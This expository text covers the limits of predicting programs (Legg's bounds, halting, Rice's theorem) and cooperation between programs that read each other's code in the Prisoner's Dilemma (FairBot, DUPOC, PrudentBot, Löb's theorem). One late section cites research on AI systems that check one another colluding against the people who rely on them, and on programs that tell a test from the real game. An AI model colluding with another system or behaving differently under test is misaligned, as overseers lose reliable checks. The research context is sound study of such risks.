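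Legg's last theorem shows that someone may have the source code of a very powerful predictor and be unable to prove that it is one. Suppose a program searches through all proofs in a consistent system of axioms for one showing that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then outputs p. The search program needs only a fixed amount of code and about log₂ n bits to record n. If it found a proof, p would have a complexity not much above log₂ n, but p must have a complexity of at least n − c. These bounds contradict each other for large n, so no such proof exists, although there are infinitely many such predictors. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible from about n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and language.

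### Does complexity limit prediction but not possession?

A program's complexity limits which texts it can hold, since a program that carries its partner's source code must contain the information in both. Legg's lower bound doesn't show that complexity also limits which programs a program can predict from their source code, because the bound concerns a predictor that has to learn a whole class of sequences from their bits alone.

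If the predictor receives the source code, a very short program is often enough:

```
exec(open(0).read())
```

These 20 characters of Python read the text of a program that takes no input and run it, so they print whatever that program prints. This simulator gets the output right as long as the program halts, even if the program is a thousand pages long and far more complex than the simulator.

The diagonal argument applies only to predictors that always halt, so it doesn't show that the simulator is ever wrong. A program that runs the simulator on its own source code and then reverses the result will never halt, because each simulation starts another. The simulator never halts on that program either, so it makes no prediction that could be false.

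A programmer who wants an answer every time can limit the simulator to T steps and have it output 0 if the simulated program has not finished by then. The limit takes only about log₂ T more bits, or about 20 bits for a million steps. The new predictor always halts but can be wrong about programs that run for more than T steps.

Let h now be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. She can also use Legg's trick and build h into the predictor. Given a program of at most n bits, the predictor runs all such programs side by side until h of them have halted. If the given program is among them, the predictor outputs that program's result. If not, the program will never halt. This predictor is right about every program of at most n bits, and is itself about n bits long.

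A predictor that always halts needs at least about n bits to be right about every halting program of at most n bits. Let P be such a predictor. The program b, which does the opposite of what P predicts it will do, also halts, and P is wrong about it, so b must have more than n bits. But b need be only a constant c bits longer than P, so P has at least n − c bits. This is the same bound as Legg's, although P receives the source code of the program it has to predict. Since P already has that code, the extra bits describe which programs halt.

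So there are limits of length, of computability and of time, and each predictor runs into a different one:

| Predictor | Length | Does it always halt? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program until it halts | constant | no | gives no answer for programs that never halt |
| Runs the program for at most T steps | constant plus about log₂ T bits | yes | can be wrong about programs that need more than T steps |
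| Has the number of halting programs of up to n bits | about n bits | yes | can be wrong about programs of more than n bits |

Length limits only the predictor in the last row, which must always halt and cover every program up to a given size. For one pair of programs, length hardly matters. If B takes no input and outputs a single bit, either "output 0" or "output 1" predicts it correctly. Both are as short as programs get, but finding out which one is right is hard.

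### Running out of time

A program that does the opposite of what a predictor P predicts needs about as much time as P, because it only has to rebuild its own text, run P and flip the answer. Suppose A and B must both move within 1,000,000 steps, and A uses P to predict B's move, which takes 900,000 steps on B's text. If B does the opposite of P's prediction and its other work takes 1,000 steps, B finishes after 901,000 steps, within the limit, and P's prediction is wrong.

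The simulator with a clock of 1,000,000 steps would predict this B correctly, and it may be far shorter than P. But it needs at least 901,000 steps to simulate B to the end, plus the overhead of simulation. If each simulated step takes two real ones, it needs more than 1,800,000 steps, and A misses the deadline. A's text has plenty of room for a program that would get the right answer, but A doesn't have enough steps to run it.

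A longer predictor can sometimes need less running time, because it could contain a table of answers worked out in advance and look up the program it receives. But even a table for all texts of up to 100 bits would have more than 10^30 entries.

A cleverer method might predict what some programs will do faster than running them would, but no method can do this for all programs. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* argues this by considering a universal computer, which can simulate itself and so act as its own predictor. Suppose it could always find the result of one of its own computations in fewer steps than the computation takes. Among all its programs with a given output, choose one that takes the fewest steps. The faster prediction would be another program with the same output and fewer steps, which contradicts the choice. The paper concludes that every universal predictor is "too slow"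 for certain tasks, including predicting some of its own actions.

Knowing a program's length doesn't tell us how long to wait for it to halt. Let Σ(n) be the largest number that a program of at most n bits can output. The same paper states that, for some constant c, a program of n bits either halts in fewer than Σ(n + c) steps or never halts. If we could calculate Σ(n + c), the simulator could use it as a time limit. But Σ eventually grows at least as fast as any computable function, so any limit that a programmer could compute from n is too short for some programs that halt.

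Computing time also matters in Legg's results on sequences. He proves that some individual sequences can be learned only by complex predictors, and that all of these sequences are extremely slow to generate. If some program produces the n-th bit of a sequence in fewer than 2^n steps for all n from some point on, then one fixed predictor learns the sequence, however complex it is. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. The predictor's own program is short and never changes, but the method is impractical, since after only 20 bits it takes up to about 4.4 trillion steps. Replacing 2^n with a much faster-growing computable function, such as 2^(2^n), gives the same result with a different fixed predictor.

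### Rice's theorem

So far, P had to predict a program's exact output. Even an easier question, such as whether a program ever outputs 1, has no general answer. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure that always halts can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether that program has it.

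Kleene's theorem gives a quick proof. Suppose a procedure D decides the property. Choose a program g that has the property and a program w that lacks it. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program b that runs D on its own text. If D classifies b as having the property, b then behaves exactly like w and so lacks it. If D classifies b as lacking the property, b behaves exactly like g and so has it. D is wrong about b in both cases, so no procedure can decide the property.

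By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts on every input, whether it always gives the same output, or whether it behaves in the same way as a given program. The program in an earlier example recognised its own text but not that of an altered version with the same behaviour. No improvement could make it recognise exactly the programs that behave as it does.

The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is or how often it contains the letter c. It also doesn't cover running time, because two programs can give the same outputs at very different speeds. But the diagonal argument still works for running time. *Computational Theory of Biological Function I* considers a predictor that distinguishes programs that run in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the input's length, from programs that run in exponential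 time. SPITE runs this predictor on its own code. If the prediction is "polynomial", SPITE does an exponentially long calculation on its input, and if it is "exponential", SPITE can stop at once, so the prediction is wrong either way.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs. It leaves a great deal possible:

- A procedure can cover a restricted language. In the language TINY, for example, every program finishes, so running a program always settles what it does.
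- A procedure can make errors in one direction only. A tool that checks programs for a certain kind of mistake may reject every program that contains it, at the price of also rejecting some that don't.
- Programmers can supply more than the program. If they attach a proof that it behaves as intended, another program can check the proof.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. If a machine with 10 bits of memory and no input has not halted after 1,024 steps, it has been in one of its 1,024 states twice and will repeat itself forever. The same test would work in principle on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, but the laptop has about 2^64,000,000,000 states, and running it for that many steps would take too long.

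Many programs are easy to predict. `print(0)` clearly prints 0, and a few minutes of reading is enough to predict the pair in which one program prints its partner's length and the other counts a letter. The program b is hard for P to predict because its programmer designed it to do the opposite of what P predicts. A programmer who gains from being predictable can instead write a program whose next move is plain from its text, and in some games two such programs can predict each other's moves.

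## How do programs that read each other's code cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, who each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Typical payoffs are:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| First player defects | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

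Both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each 3, to mutual defection, which gives each 1, but Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives three arguments for defecting. First, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Second, a defector gets at least 1, while a cooperator may get 0. The third and strongest argument is that defecting earns more whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

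According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested a game of this kind in early 1950 by persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other for earlier moves, which is impossible in a single round.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes Howard's account of an argument for cooperating. Two perfectly rational players in the same situation should reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum, so the real choice is between mutual cooperation, which gives 3 each, and mutual defection, which gives 1 each. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the other player reasons in the same way, but programs that receive each other's source code can check this assumption.

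### Submitting a program instead of a move

Suppose each player submits a program instead of a move. An organiser gives each program the other's text as input, and the program outputs C or D. If a program never halts, its move is D. In the notation used so far, if the players submit A and B, their moves are run(A, B) and run(B, A).

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would earn more by submitting a different program while the other player keeps hers. Two programs that always output D are one such equilibrium, because neither responds to the other's text, but other equilibria exist.

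According to Barasz and colleagues, the economist Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that always gives an answer, cooperates with an exact copy of itself, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Ken Binmore had also considered players who exchange their programs before the game, but he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Ariel Rubinstein returned to the idea in a 1998 book, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

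In this game, programs don't have to contain their opponent's text because they receive it as input. But a program may need its own text, either to compare it with the opponent's or to work out how the opponent will respond to it. It can produce this text the way a quine does. The organiser can instead give each program its own text, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* assumes for convenience, without changing the results.

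### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares texts. It outputs C if the opponent's text is the same as its own, and D otherwise. In Python:

```
s='s=%r;print("DC"[open(0).read()==s%%s])';print("DC"[open(0).read()==s%s])
```

This program, which we call M, is the self-recognising program from earlier with a different output. The comparison gives False or True, which Python treats as 0 or 1, so M prints the first or second letter of `DC`.

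If both players submit M, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other text, M defects against it, and she gets at most 1. So M against M is a program equilibrium.

M only checks whether the opponent's source code matches one particular text, which the programmer has analysed in advance. It never runs the opponent or analyses what its code does, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

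The drawback is that M rejects every other text, including programs that would have cooperated. Suppose a player adds a space before the last `print` in her copy of M. As in the earlier example, the altered program then accepts the text of M instead of its own, so it cooperates with M while M defects. She scores 3 points fewer than if she had submitted M unchanged, and her opponent scores 2 more. If she also adds the space inside the string, the altered program recognises its own copies, but it and M defect against each other.

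*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different version of the same program. Neither programmer wants to defect, yet both get 1. A programmer could make M ignore spaces or give it a list of acceptable texts, but she would have to anticipate each variation. Barasz and colleagues object that with a list, all the relevant reasoning happens outside the program.

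### Cooperating with a different program

The double recursion theorem gives a pair of programs that each cooperate only with the other:

```
n=0;s='n=%d;s=%r;print("DC"[open(0).read()==s%%(1-n,s)])';print("DC"[open(0).read()==s%(1-n,s)])
```

As before, the partner begins with `n=1`. Call the two programs A and B. Each builds its partner's text and compares it with the input. Against its own copy, each defects:

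| | Opponent submits A | Opponent submits B |
|---|---|---|
| Player submits A | 1 each | 3 each |
| Player submits B | 3 each | 1 each |

A against B is a program equilibrium for the same reason as M against M, but the players have to agree beforehand who submits which program. If both submit A, they get 1 each, and either could raise both payoffs to 3 by switching to B. The programmer can avoid this problem by making both programs accept either text, testing whether the input is in the list `[s%(0,s),s%(1,s)]`.

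A pair of different programs is more useful when the players want an unequal bargain. Suppose A always cooperates with B, while B cooperates with A two times in three. A's player then gets 2 on average and B's gets about 3.67. If each program defects against any text but its partner's, a player who submits something else gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Because the two programs behave differently, their texts differ, and each has to recognise the other's text.

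Tennenholtz proved in general which payoffs players can reach in this way. They are the pairs of average payoffs that the players could get by randomizing their moves independently, and that give each player at least what she could guarantee herself against the most hostile opponent, which is 1 in this game. The game therefore has many program equilibria, and game theory alone doesn't tell the players which one to choose.

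### Copying a simulated opponent

A program that cooperates with more than a fixed list of texts has to determine what its opponent will do. The obvious method is for the program to run its opponent on the program's own text and copy the resulting move. But if both players submit such a program, neither halts, as in matching pennies, so the organiser's rule sets both moves to D.

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld fixes this with a small change. The new program, G, cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move.

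When G plays against G, each program in the chain has a probability ε of being the last. If N is the average number of programs in the chain, including the one that starts it, then N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, so N = 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the chain has more than 1,000 programs about once in 23,000 games. The last program cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players' programs always cooperate. In matching pennies the same remedy produced only coin flips, because one of the programs reversed each bit it received.

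Oesterheld compares G with tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. G does the same, except that its earlier rounds are simulations.

A large ε makes the chain short, but it also gives a defector more undeserved cooperation. To find the limit, suppose the other player submits a program X that cooperates with probability q when it receives G's text. G then cooperates with probability

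p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

G simulates a separate run of X with its own random choices, so the two actual moves are independent. The average payoff to X's player is

3qp + 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

If X always cooperates (q = 1), this is 3. If X always defects (q = 0), it is 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only if ε > 1/2. But defecting occasionally can raise X's score at smaller ε. If X lowers q from 1 by a small amount δ, its player gains about 2δ by sometimes getting 5 points instead of 3. But G also cooperates less often, by (1 − ε)δ, and X's player loses 3 points each time G defects as a result. Lowering q therefore doesn't help if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 1/3. For these values of ε, larger reductions don't help either, because the q² term is negative.

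| ε | Average number of programs in a chain | Payoff for always defecting | Best payoff against G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 3, by always cooperating |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3, by always cooperating |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.017, by cooperating 5 times in 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.125, by cooperating half the time |

So G against G is a program equilibrium for these payoffs if ε is greater than 0 and at most 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of 2/3, but for a game in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5. Defecting then gains 1 point over mutual cooperation instead of 2, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ 3(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 2/3.

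G responds only to what the opponent does, so spaces, variable names and programming style don't affect it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* adds that simulation works on programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything. However, G needs at least as much time as the opponent it simulates, and against a program that always defects it gets 1 − ε on average instead of 1.

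The method is harder to use with three players. If each program simulates the other two with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For ε below 1/2 this is more than one, and the simulations may multiply forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence sets a maximum simulation depth, and each simulated program receives the sequence with some of its first numbers removed, which gives it a smaller maximum. With this shared randomness, simulation can achieve essentially all the payoffs that text matching can, including some that no simulation-based program can achieve without it.

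### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that looks for a proof instead of running its opponent. It cooperates if there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot goes back to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev.

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Programs and proofs are texts, which can be encoded as numbers, so a statement about what a program does becomes a statement about numbers. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, so checking a proof is routine even if finding one is hard.

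FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the program will do so. If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, there is no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it.

Two FairBots always cooperate with each other. This is puzzling because each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so it also seems consistent for both to find no proof and defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

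Write □P for the statement "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The formula □P → P means "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this formula only when it can also prove P itself. If it could prove the formula for every statement P, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

For two FairBots, let P₁ be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and P₂ the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does, so □P₁ → P₂ is true, and likewise □P₂ → P₁. The system can prove both implications by examining the code. Let P be "P₁ and P₂". A proof of P would give proofs of P₁ and P₂, which would make both programs cooperate. So the system proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Proofs of P₁ and P₂ therefore exist,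 and both programs cooperate.

There is no matching argument for defection. A proof that both programs will defect wouldn't make them defect, because they act on proofs of cooperation.

The theorem's own proof uses the same kind of self-reference as a quine. Logic has a counterpart of Kleene's theorem, the diagonal lemma, which supplies a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if there is a proof of Ψ, then P". Suppose the system proves □P → P. It then also proves each of these lines:

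| | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ → (□Ψ → P) | the meaning of Ψ |
| 2 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P) | a proof of Ψ, joined to line 1, gives a proof of □Ψ → P |
| 3 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | if a proof exists, checking it proves that it exists |
| 4 | □Ψ → □P | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □Ψ → P | line 4 and the assumption □P → P |
| 6 | Ψ | line 5 is what Ψ means |
| 7 | □Ψ | lines 1 to 6 are a proof of Ψ, and the system can check it |
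| 8 | P | lines 5 and 7 |

FairBot against FairBot is a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides the check into two parts, whether the programs cooperate with each other and whether any other program would earn more. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. No other program would earn more, because FairBot cooperates only if its opponent does, so an opponent can't earn 5 by defecting and the most it can earn is 3.

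Two FairBots cooperate even if their source code is different, or written in different programming languages, because the argument uses only what each program does when a proof exists.

### Proofs of limited length

Strictly speaking, FairBot is not a program, because no procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. A real program has to stop searching at some point. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) therefore study programs that check every possible proof of at most k characters. They call the limited version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

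The limit seems to bring back the regress. To cooperate with its copy, DUPOC would apparently have to prove that the copy finds a proof that the original finds a proof, and so on, and no such chain fits into k characters. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC would do against itself, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the search would fail and DUPOC would defect.

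DUPOC does cooperate with its copy when k is large enough. The argument uses Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be the statement that DUPOC with limit k cooperates with its copy. By examining the code, the proof system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. By the theorem, the system then has a single proof that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold. Applying this proof to a particular k adds little more than the length of k written out, so when k is large the resulting proof is far shorter than k characters and the search finds it. This avoids the endless chain by using one self-referential sentence, as Löb's original proof does.

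CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks more generous than DUPOC. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion, it finds a proof and defects. But when k is large, the same theorem implies that there is a short proof that two copies of CUPOD will both defect, so both defect and get 1 each, compared with 3 each for two copies of DUPOC.

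A third program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove the weaker statement that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. For large k, it cooperates with both a copy of itself and DUPOC.

Searching through every string is hopeless in practice, since an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10^100 strings of 50 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the programs check the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works for opponents the programmer has anticipated. They left open whether a cleverer search would find such proofs for a wide range of opponents.

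### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a particular proof system.

Exchanging C and D throughout the text of DUPOC gives CUPOD. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC will defect. The same exchange turns each of these statements into the other. Duclaux and colleagues designed their system so that exchanging C and D in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, which means that either both searches succeed or both fail.

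If both searches succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. DUPOC would then have proved a false statement, that CUPOD cooperates, but the proof system proves only true ones. So both searches fail, and both programs make their default moves. DUPOC defects and gets 5, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

Critch and colleagues had considered and rejected this symmetry argument because an ordinary proof checker doesn't treat the letters C and D alike. Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem with an axiom under which C and D stand for 0 and 1 in an unspecified order. Their result doesn't automatically carry over to systems that lack this symmetry. They also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

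### Proving that a search fails

DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious defect and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests.

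The second test needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that such a program cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that a statement has no proof in a system also proves that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in Peano Arithmetic with an extra axiom, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

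When a search is limited to proofs of at most k characters and fails, the system can always prove that it fails by checking every candidate, but that proof may need more than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, within the limit, that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it finds none and defects, and the statement that it defects is true but has no proof of at most k characters.

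As a result, some simple games remain unsettled. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DUPOC because its search fails, but nobody knows whether DUPOC can prove within its own limit that the search fails. If DUPOC can, both get 3; otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 5. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with PrudentBot, whose second test can also require a proof that a search fails. PrudentBot can use stronger axioms for that test, but they point out that a program with a limit on proof length can only raise the limit. Critch and colleagues had left open whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proofs, though they thought existing methods might be enough to design one.

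### When the two players choose different designs

Simulation and proof were meant to avoid depending on exact copies, so programs that use them should also cooperate with one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that they do. One example is FairBot against G, the program that simulates with random stopping. G either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot cooperates, G does too. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that G cooperates. So if it is provable that G cooperates, then G cooperates. By Löb's theorem, it follows that G's cooperation is provable, so both programs cooperate.

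The next table gives the average payoff to the program in each row. G has ε = 0.01. Because G sometimes cooperates with a constant defector, PrudentBot only requires an opponent to defect against one at least 90% of the time.

| | M (exact copies) | G | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (exact copies) | 3 | 1.04 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| G | 0.99 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
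| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Always D | 1 | 1.04 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

G, FairBot and PrudentBot each get 3 in every pairing among themselves, and every such pairing is a program equilibrium. M cooperates with none of them. If PrudentBot required its opponent to defect against a constant defector 99.9% of the time, it would defect against G, which defects against one only 99% of the time.

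### Seeing only part of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that don't receive their opponent's exact text. In their model, a program receives a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. They are interested in AI systems that have to check on one another, where cooperation would be collusion against the people relying on the check.

They prove that partial information about the opponent's program doesn't help if each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. The only outcomes of program equilibria are then the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection, because each player can defect without losing the opponent's cooperation. The same problem arises when a program observes its opponent only on a few test inputs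 and the opponent can tell a test from the real game.

They also ran experiments with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and the two constant programs. With full information, the game had equilibria with complete, partial and no cooperation. They then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, though the equilibrium in which everyone defects still existed. Cooperation was generally lower with less information. The results depend on which eight programs are available and on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes are unproved. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation.

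### Why the limits on prediction do so little harm

M needs only the two source texts to choose its move. G and DUPOC must determine something about what their opponent will do. The diagonal argument shows that no method that always halts can predict every program, but G and DUPOC can cooperate reliably with each other because neither has to predict every program.

DUPOC defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. Defecting is safe whatever the opponent does, so DUPOC needs to be right about its opponent only when it cooperates. Suppose a programmer tries to defeat it with the diagonal construction. Her program runs DUPOC's search for a proof that her program will cooperate, defects if the search succeeds, and cooperates if it fails. The search cannot succeed, because her program would then defect and the proved statement would be false. So her program cooperates, but DUPOC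 cannot prove that it will and defects. She gets 0 and DUPOC's player gets 5.

Both methods work because players who want the program's cooperation have good reason to submit code it can predict, whereas the evader in matching pennies wins by being hard to predict. A player gets 3 from DUPOC only if her program cooperates in a way that DUPOC can verify, so she has a reason to write clear code. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC won't cooperate with a program too tangled to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. The code can be less clear for G, which only has to run the opponent, but the opponent must finish running.
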